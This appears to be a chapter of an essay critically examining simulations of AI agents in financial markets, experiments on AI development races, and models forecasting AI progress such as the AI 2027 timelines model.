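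The wording of the instructions also affects how investors choose. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and money and called the two choices Action A and Action B, fewer investors chose the action equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suggest that financial language triggers a risk aversion that the model acquired in training. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the risk of default did not affect the model's decisions, since that risk should worry a risk-averse investor. A bank's real instructions would be much longer than either prompt and would probably include limits on losses.

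Systems also change. The wage-gap study already used a later DeepSeek model, and the choices of R1-0528 are not data on its successors.

Finally, people may overrule the systems. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms already used AI agents. But in April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had yet to deploy such tools in ways that pose systemic risk (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Both statements can be true, because the number of firms that use agents doesn't show what the agents may do without approval.

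### Reading beliefs from written reasoning

To find out why the language models disagreed, Anand and colleagues gave each investor's written reasoning to another language model, which identified what the investor believed about the others and how that belief led to its decision. Investors stayed if they expected the others to stay, and redeemed if they expected the others to redeem or considered both equally likely.

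The method makes such a tidy result likely. The prompt gives the second model the investor's final decision, states that the investor commits to one belief that drives this decision, and asks the model to find that belief. Suppose an investor's reasoning considers both possibilities at length and ends with "redeem". A reader who knows the ending and has to name a single belief behind it will probably choose the pessimistic one. The link between beliefs and decisions then comes partly from the instructions. The researchers could check this by hiding the decision and the final answer from the second model and seeing whether it finds the same beliefs.

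Even a perfect summary of the model's written reasoning might not explain its decision. The paper argues that reasoning written before the answer is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. This is plausible, since the model computes its answer partly from the text it has already written. But it also uses the prompt, which could make "redeem" the likelier answer from the start, and the reasoning could merely justify that answer. To test whether a stated belief affects the decision, researchers could change "the others will probably stay" to "the others will probably redeem" in the middle of the reasoning, let the model continue, and see how often the decision changes.

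The numerical part of the analysis is more convincing. The researchers also extracted from the reasoning texts the number of redemptions at which staying stops being worthwhile. The average was exactly right at nearly every value of θ, including 20 at a θ of 0.6. At 0.55 it was 13.6 instead of 13.3. R1-0528 could clearly solve the equation in its prompt, though this doesn't show how it chose between two outcomes that the equation allows.

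In some of the reasoning with private signals, the system identified the problem as a "global game", the textbook name for this kind of model, so it may have recalled a published solution. Such data leakage matters less here than in a simulation of people, because a deployed system could recall the same solution. But the prompt described the signals as uniformly distributed around θ within a stated range, and no real investor receives market news in that form. Anand and colleagues tried their plain-language prompt only without private signals, so they don't know whether models with private signals would still agree if the textbook clues were missing.

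### What changes with the system

The choice of AI system is a form of structural uncertainty. A researcher with only the Q-learning version could have produced anything from a full run to no run by varying the learning rate and the recovery after default. But they could not have learned from any of those settings that a language model, given the payoff formula, ignores the risk of default.

A policy's effect can also depend on the type of AI investor. Making the fund's assets easier to sell reduced unnecessary redemptions by language models, as the theory predicts. It made little difference to Q-learning investors when default was possible and signals were accurate, because they redeemed at almost every value of θ. Raising the recovery after default reduced redemptions by the Q-learning investors, but it should have little effect on the language models, because it doesn't change the average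 return on which they based their decisions.

"Language model" is itself too broad a category. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated bank run. In each of 12 rounds, fifteen depositors, all played by the same model, chose a probability of withdrawing their money, and the program drew their actions from these probabilities. In another game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. The researchers also let depositors form a coalition whose members promised to keep their money in the bank and had to give notice before leaving.

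| Model | Bank survives | Bank survives with a coalition | Borrower repays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to estimate a survival rate precisely, but a difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is hard to attribute to chance. A regulator would have concluded that AI depositors are calm after testing only DeepSeek, or that they always run after testing only GLM. DeepSeek also did not do as well in the lending game. The coalition rescued the bank completely with some models and had no effect with another.

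Varying the parameters would not have exposed these differences between models. Fu and colleagues repeated the bank-run simulation with four of the models under more favourable financial conditions. The bank survived in 3 of 20 simulations, compared with 1 of 20 under the original conditions. Replacing any of those four models with DeepSeek, and changing nothing else, would have changed the survival rate much more.

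The bank failed in 77 per cent of the runs without a coalition or other agreement. The researchers chose parameters that made both survival and failure possible, so this figure is not an estimate of how often AI depositors would break a real bank. The experiment is much better evidence that the models differ.

### Why matching market patterns is a weak test

Many simulated markets, unlike the redemption game, produce share prices, and their designers usually validate them by checking for patterns found in real prices. One is fat-tailed returns, where extreme price changes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If returns were normally distributed, a daily change of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years of trading, but major stock indices have had several in the past century. Another is clustered volatility, where large changes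 tend to follow large changes, whether up or down.

A program without any traders can produce both extreme returns and clustered volatility. Suppose it draws each day's return from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 per cent on nine days out of ten and 3 per cent on the rest. Changes of more than five times the overall standard deviation then occur about once every 400 days. If the turbulent days come in long spells, volatility also clusters. The modeller can adjust the numbers until the patterns resemble those of a real market.

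Many mechanisms could cause the turbulent spells. News may arrive in bursts, traders may switch between following trends and buying cheap shares, or funds that have borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall. AI agents that respond alike to the same signal could also cause them. The cause matters for policy because requiring firms to use different AI models might calm the market if similar AI agents are the cause, but would do nothing about bursts of news.

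The test is especially weak for AI trading because economists documented both patterns in the 1960s, before AI traders existed. A simulator with no AI traders can therefore pass, so passing is not evidence for assumptions about how AI traders behave.

More specific outcomes can also have more than one possible cause. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning and found that the traders earned the high profits of a cartel without any agreement or communication. Two mechanisms could produce this collusion, so a regulator who saw only the profits would not know which one had caused it.

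Comparing AI traders with a theoretical benchmark helps show what they have learned. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to train investors in a market where returns were predictable to a realistic degree. They then compared these investors with an ideal trader who knows exactly how the market works. The AI traders behaved in similar ways to the ideal trader, but in some cases to a lesser degree. This test is more demanding than checking whether a simulation produces fat tails, because it examines the traders' decisions directly, but it can't establish whether real funds use traders trained this way.

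To distinguish between explanations of real market turbulence, researchers would need records of who traded. For example, if shared AI models cause herding, then after a surprise announcement, firms that use the same model should trade more alike than firms with similar holdings that use different models.

### The Bank of England's work on herding

In January 2026, British lawmakers called for AI stress tests of the financial system. Experts had told their committee that AI-driven trading might increase herding, or imitative trading, and so raise the risk of a crisis (The Star, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), rejecting the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait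 and see".

Her letter said that the Bank was developing simulation methods with international counterparts. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the aim as finding the conditions under which AI agents might herd and worsen a period of market stress. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the work could also explore how the agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

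On 4 June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a simulation of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will place portfolio managers driven by language models in an agent-based market, compare them with managers that follow written rules, and examine what strengthens or weakens correlated decisions. The announcement contains no results. The closest published evidence is the redemption experiment, whose authors include economists at the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank, writing in their own names.

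At a conference in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden warned that agents could cause a market "meltdown" if they all respond in the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The redemption experiment supports this concern only in part. Thirty Q-learning investors moved together, but thirty copies of one language model with identical instructions did not when the theory allowed two outcomes. Using the same model therefore does not guarantee herding, and a simulation that assumed it did would exaggerate the risk in some markets.

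Project Logos could test this directly by giving the same news to managers that share a model and to managers that use different ones. Its results would still depend on which models and instructions the designers chose. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to disclose what types of AI they use and how they trained them. If the disclosures also covered instructions and human overrides, the central banks could simulate the mix that firms use and compare the simulated trades with those the same firms made after a real shock.

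## Races between AI developers

An AI developer that slows down to test its systems may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. This pressure could lead every developer to take risks that none would take without rivals. A simulation of such a race needs inputs for developers' behaviour, such as whether they cut corners when they fall behind, and for the hazard, which is the chance that fast development ends in catastrophe. Researchers can measure behaviour by putting people or AI systems into a race and recording what they choose. They have no record from which to estimate the hazard, because no such catastrophe has happened.

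### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers from an online recruitment platform and had each play a company. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

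The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if all of them were.

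An average race has nine rounds. If both players always choose safe development, each gets 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. At the two higher levels, both would do better if both always played safe. But a player whose rival always plays safe can finish half a step ahead by making a single unsafe choice. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 7 per cent chance of a setback.

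The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 entered the main analysis. Their two main preregistered predictions were that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles in a separate task, would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction, and about 56 per cent of choices were unsafe in both groups.

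They then added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which 64 per cent of choices were unsafe. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the regression, which is the better test because it accounts for paired players influencing each other. The groups also played months apart and came from different populations. South Africans made up about 70 per cent of the new group and 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. So it isn't clear that people responded to the level of risk.

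They responded more clearly to their rivals. When a rival had just made an unsafe choice, their odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048), but this estimate applies only when both players had just played safe. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose unsafe development again. These results would fit cautious players who lose patience when they trail, but they don't support a general rule that players who are behind take more risks.

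Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their main findings come from exploratory analyses chosen after their registered predictions failed. Researchers who try several regressions with several predictors will sometimes get a p-value just below 0.05 by chance. In the type of regression they had registered, the p-values for the rival's last choice and for race position were both slightly above 0.05. A new sample, with these two predictions registered in advance, would test the effects better than further analysis of the old one. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the results are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

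### Four strategies fitted to three averages

To explain the results, the researchers built a simulation with four strategies. Some players always play safe and some always play unsafe. A third type starts safe and then copies the rival's last choice, and a fourth starts unsafe and then copies. In a simulated population, players now and then compare their earnings with someone else's and may switch to that person's strategy. The chance of switching is

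1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings))

where β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. A few players also pick a strategy at random.

When β, the strength of imitation, is 2, players are almost certain to copy a strategy that earns 10 points more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that with strong imitation the simulation predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe choices at the three levels of risk, whereas people chose unsafely 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01 and raise the rate of random switching to get close to the human figures. At that β, players copy a strategy that earns 10 points more only 52.5 per cent of the time.

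Fitting three averages doesn't establish that people follow these four strategies. If players picked one of the strategies at random and ignored their earnings, exactly half of all choices would be unsafe, because every strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. This null model comes within 6 percentage points of the human figure in two groups and within 14 in the third. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing how people played. The simulation is still a useful account of how copying could keep unsafe choices going.

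### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself, and compared 60 players per model with 340 people. Over the first five rounds, unsafe choices made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely 54 per cent of the time, close to the 56 per cent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

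Groups with similar averages can behave very differently. The researchers used a program to sort players by their choices and positions in those five rounds, and it found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while GPT-5-nano fell into three of them 95 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. The paper's title is based on this difference, but the comparison favours people because the 340 human players were different individuals, while the 60 players for each model were one system with the same instructions. A fairer test would have one person play 60 races, or compare the human group with a mixture of many models.

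The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent, whereas people behaved almost the same at 60 and 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano played mostly safe at every risk level.

It is harder to tell how the models react to a rival. For each model, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict its next choice from five facts, including the rival's last choice. The predictions for Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the rival's last choice, which looks like reciprocity. But both players were copies of the same model and responded in the same way to the level of risk, so each one's last choice predicted the other's next choice even if neither was reacting to the other. The researchers recognise this. Racing the model against a programmed opponent whose choices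 the researchers set would distinguish reciprocity from a shared response to risk.

The rival's last choice was the most useful of the five facts for predicting people's choices, too. But the program's balanced accuracy on human choices was only 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A modeller who copied this reaction into a simulation might be including a real tendency, but it would leave most of what people did unexplained.

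### Did the models follow the game?

A language model can return a valid choice in every round without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could recall the rules, work out the current state and calculate payoffs. This small model was not among the seven compared with people.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
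| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A researcher who asked this model only about the rules would have concluded that it understood the game. The larger models may well do better, but the audit can't show that they do.

The researchers also kept the rules the same but presented the game through different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Play in six of the stories differed from play in a plain, abstract version by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but none of the stories made a difference when Q meant safe. The letters don't affect the payoffs, so a player who understood the game should have ignored them. However, the model failed a comprehension test for this version, and the researchers had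 not fully separated the choice of letters from other differences between runs. They rightly treat the result as evidence that the model is sensitive to the prompt rather than as a finding about strategy.

In another comparison, the researchers gave the model a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice. The share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3 per cent of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up later, as each choice changed the situation in the next round.

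Instructions about character had far larger effects. Replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The designer of a simulated race could therefore decide its outcome with a one-sentence description of the executive. Human players' appetite for risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

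These experiments don't measure the behaviour of AI developers. The volunteers played for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe caused by one laboratory could hurt everyone, including careful rivals. Researchers could change the game so that one player's setback wipes out both players' earnings. They could also recruit people who manage real development projects, but neither change would let them estimate how likely a real catastrophe is.

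### Three laboratories and an assumed hazard

A model of the real race has to quantify that hazard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

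Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster development also adds to the danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. The model adds up the danger over the takeoff period into a cumulative hazard, H, and converts it into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H)

A cumulative hazard, H, of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent. Going slower lowers H by allowing more safety research before each new level of capability, but raises it by adding months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

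In the main results, the three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. How far these figures can be trusted depends on the inputs, whose status Gan explains clearly.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
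|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement in the same scenario |
| Probability under strict safety rules | 40% | Judgement in the same scenario, which Gan applies to a 12-month pause |
| Number of leading companies | 3 | The same scenario |
| Share of computing power for capability research when racing | 50% | Imposed |
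| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's value | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Benefit of safety research | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% judgement |
| Advantage of arriving a month earlier | Odds of winning rise by about 8% | Fitted so that racing laboratories choose the imposed 50% |

None of the inputs in the table is estimated from data. Two are fitted to judgements and assumptions, so "calibrated" is a weaker claim here than it was for the Scottish farms, where the model had to match a survey. Gan accordingly calls the calibration illustrative.

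In the comparison of 18 months with 69, the 18 months was an input to the model, as was the 75 per cent. The modellers adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories matched both figures. Only the 69 months and the 6 per cent are results, and they depend on laboratories cutting research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. The laboratories still finish because computing power doubles every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times as large after 69 months. If that growth slowed, laboratories devoting the same share to research would take much longer to finish.

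The fit can't determine the contest completely either, because it fixes only the product of the size of the prize and the advantage of arriving early, just as the incident reports fixed only the product of the harm rate and the reporting share. Records of how customers switch after a rival releases a better model could help separate the two, since they would give some idea of what a month's lead is worth.

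### Which cause gets the credit

Gan identifies two reasons why racing laboratories go faster than the common rule allows. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

The two reasons reinforce each other. For a single laboratory, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent through discounting (money sooner is worth more) and 2.5 per cent through better odds of winning, or 2.75 per cent in all. Since it counts only a third of the hazard, it will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by at least three times as much, 8.25 percentage points. At a 25 per cent chance of survival, that would raise the chance to about 27 per cent. The model can switch off either cause, or both:

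| Causes at work | Reduction in hazard required for a month's delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points | 75% |
| Externality only | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points | 12% |
| Contest only | 1 × 2.75 = 2.75 points | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 points | 6% |

Removing both the contest and the externality lowers the probability from 75 to 6 per cent, a fall of 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls to 12 per cent, so the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91 per cent. If the externality is removed first, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent. Both calculations are correct. The externality triples the damage the contest does, so the contest's share is larger while the externality is still present. Sobol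 indices report this interaction separately, whereas here the joint effect is counted towards whichever cause is removed first.

Gan also averages the two orders, which gives the contest 65 per cent of the credit and the externality 35. With two causes, this average is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result. It treats the causes evenly, but it is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict a policy's effect. A government that could weaken the contest but do nothing about the externality should use the first calculation, while one that had already made laboratories pay for the risks they impose on others should use the second.

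The answer also changes with the assumed hazard. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| Share of the gap credited to the contest | Hazard of 75% | Hazard of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, the main cause is the contest at the higher hazard and the externality at the lower one. The cause differs because the contest was fitted to account for whatever the other assumptions left unexplained. When the hazard is lower, a month's delay prevents less harm, so a weaker contest is enough to explain why laboratories would still choose the imposed research share.

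Below a hazard of about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces that share, so the calibration fails. Hazards this low are plausible. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not ask about a takeoff at full speed, so their figures should be lower than the probability the model requires, but nobody knows by how much.

### Looking for policies that hold up

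If nobody can estimate the hazard, a modeller can run every policy across the hazard's whole plausible range and look for one that does tolerably well throughout, instead of the best policy at one assumed value. This is called exploratory modelling. The runs may be the same as in an uncertainty analysis, but the modeller does not have to say how probable each value is, and uses the results to compare policies instead of to make a forecast.

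One way to compare them is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy would have in the same circumstances. The numbers in the following example are invented. A catastrophe is a loss of 100 points. A short delay reduces the probability of catastrophe by 40 per cent but loses 4 points of benefits from AI. A long delay reduces it by 80 per cent but loses 20 points. At a hazard of 25 per cent, the short delay leaves a probability of 15 per cent, so its expected loss is 15 + 4 = 19 points. Each cell of the table gives the expected loss, with the regret in brackets.

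| Policy | Hazard of 5% | Hazard of 25% | Hazard of 75% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 (0) | 25 (6) | 75 (40) | 40 |
| Short delay | 7 (2) | 19 (0) | 49 (14) | 14 |
| Long delay | 21 (16) | 25 (6) | 35 (0) | 16 |

Each policy is best at one hazard level. The short delay has the smallest worst-case regret, so a cautious government that refused to guess the hazard might choose it.

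The modeller still has to guess when choosing the range of hazards, and that guess affects which policy is chosen. If the highest hazard in the table were 90 per cent instead of 75, the short delay would have a regret of 20 there, and the long delay would become the safest choice. If the range stopped at 5 per cent, having no limit would come out best. This method also gives an extreme hazard as much influence as a likely one, so anyone who can add a column for a very high hazard can change the result.

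The structure of the model can also decide the answer, as Gan shows. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, a slower race would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous systems, and there would be no delay whether the laboratories raced or followed the common rule. Both delays in the regret table would then have only drawbacks, and having no limit would be best in every column. Whether delay helps therefore depends on an assumption about safety research, and the model's only support for it is the judgement that strict rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the laboratories, so the common rule is best for the companies but not necessarily for society.

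Defenders of exploratory modelling can reply that a single best guess depends on the same assumptions and hides them. Running the model across the whole range of hazards shows where the best policy changes. In the example, having no limit is best below a hazard of 10 per cent, the short delay is best between 10 and 40 per cent, and the long delay is best above 40 per cent. A minister who could not defend an estimate of 23 per cent might still be able to say whether the hazard is above 10 per cent. The modeller can also vary the model's structure, running versions in which safety research achieves a lot, a little or nothing, and report which policies perform acceptably in all of them.

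The reply is sound but limited. Publishing the thresholds makes the disagreement easier to locate, but someone still has to judge whether the real value is above or below 10 per cent, and the model can't inform that judgement. The modeller also can't test structures that nobody has thought of.

Some structural assumptions, however, can be tested by experiment, including how laboratories respond to danger. In Gan's model, laboratories weigh the hazard exactly, and without the contest they cut research from 50 per cent of their computing power to a third of one per cent. The volunteers in the two-company race made as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. If the people who run laboratories are equally insensitive to the size of a risk, ending the contest would slow them much less than the model predicts. An inexpensive first test would be an experiment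 with a shared setback, run once with a prize for the winner and once without.

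## Simulated forecasts of AI progress

The AI 2027 timelines model and its successor, the AI Futures Model, estimate when AI systems will be able to do a leading AI developer's own work. They track a few totals for the developer, such as its computing power and research speed, and do not simulate interacting agents. The AI Futures Project built both models and also wrote the scenario that supplied the hazard figures for the three-laboratory race. Its models are worth examining because, unlike most agent-based simulations of AI, they have a public record. Outsiders have criticized the forecasts, and the forecasters have revised them and scored them against later events.

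### Drawing dates from judgements

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. AI 2027 used the timelines model to argue that this date was plausible. The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than the company's best programmers. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each ran the model with their own inputs.

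The simpler of its two methods extrapolates time horizons, which come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input from a distribution that the forecaster has chosen.
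2. Pick the shape of the growth curve at random, using the forecaster's probabilities.
3. Calculate how long the time horizon takes to grow to the length that a superhuman coder requires, and add a few months for such a system to become cheap.
4. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research. At the start, each day counts as about 1.1 days of progress, and the figure rises as AI improves.
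5. Record the date, and repeat many times.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | Measured by METR |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) | Judgement, informed by METR's trend |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder requires | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) | Judgement |
| Shape of growth | About 40% exponential, 40% superexponential | Judgement |
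| Shortening of each doubling in the superexponential case | 10% | Judgement, with no uncertainty |
| Present speed-up of research from AI | About 10% | Judgement |

Only the 15-minute figure comes directly from a measurement, and the model treated it as exact even though METR had reported error bars. The distribution of recorded dates is closer to a prior than to a posterior, because the program never discards draws that disagree with past data.

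### A curve that always reaches infinity

In the superexponential case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), turned this description into an equation. If the first doubling takes T₀, then

time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total never exceeds ten times T₀, however large n is. If T₀ is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon length required for a superhuman coder.

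The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate. Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months is about 250 working hours, or ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's 10 years is about 20,000 hours, or just over 16 doublings. Leaving out AI's help with research, the waiting times are:

| Horizon required | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

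The two requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve this moves the date by only eight months. A Reddit user whom titotal cites changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026.

A curve with this property could still be a good approximation for a few years, as the critique accepts, but it would need evidence. One argument for it was that METR's doubling time had been 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with 7 months over the whole period since 2019. That could equally mean a single switch to a faster exponential. With median inputs and AI's help included, the curve also clearly missed METR's earlier measurements. Applied to past years, the formula for AI's help implied that research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's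 own estimate of the gain from AI was 3 to 30 per cent. The model draws its inputs at random, so using medians simplifies it, and titotal assumes that most of the real data would fall inside the model's 80 per cent range, though near its edge.

A better fit to past data would not have shown that the forecast was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and the curves were nearly identical over the observed years. Yet one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. I think this is the most damaging part of the critique, because it applies to any forecast from so short a series.

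The authors replied that they preferred their second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code never used it, and each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead. Lifland said the fit had "informed" these ranges, yet Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80 per cent interval.

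Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and conceded several points. He agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth and accepted that a graph the team had shared widely did not represent the model. An updated version of the model treated the 10 per cent as uncertain and made his forecast dates about two years later. It also raised the probability that growth would eventually become superexponential to around 90 per cent, but titotal found no new justification for this increase.

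### Five years later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which measures progress by effective compute. This is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. People and AI systems write code, which together with computing power determines how many experiments the developer can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much each one teaches. The results make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and improves the AI systems that help write the next round of code. The model uses METR's trend to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

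The program again draws its parameters at random, and the authors say that only some of them are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". For one assumption about research taste, they cite a survey with 12 responses. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also adjust the model's dates by hand. The two disagree, and one of the authors commented that the largest part of their disagreement outside the model was a "vibes-level" difference about how fast coding agents are improving.

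With median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had predicted January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the date moved three to five years later. The developers attribute about one year of the five-year shift to revised parameter estimates, about one to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the remaining three to changes in how the model works. The new model assumes that software improvements become harder to find and that a shortage of computing power for experiments can hold research back. It also corrects a bug that had overstated AI's help. The developers write that these modelling changes affected their views more than new evidence did.

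The old model had no parameter for the cost of experiments, so a parameter sweep could not have revealed this. The new model gives only a 9 per cent probability that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. The forecasters allow for such errors by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He also extended the top of his 80 per cent interval from 2062, so that it ran from mid-2027 to 2085. That interval easily contains a five-year shift, but few outcomes could prove it wrong.

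The forecast still depends on the shape of the growth curve. The new model makes time horizons grow superexponentially by default, based on the argument that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length. When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth and kept his other parameters, his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034, a shift as large as the one from the whole revision.

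Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates changed partly because METR's data showed a shorter doubling time and partly because Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

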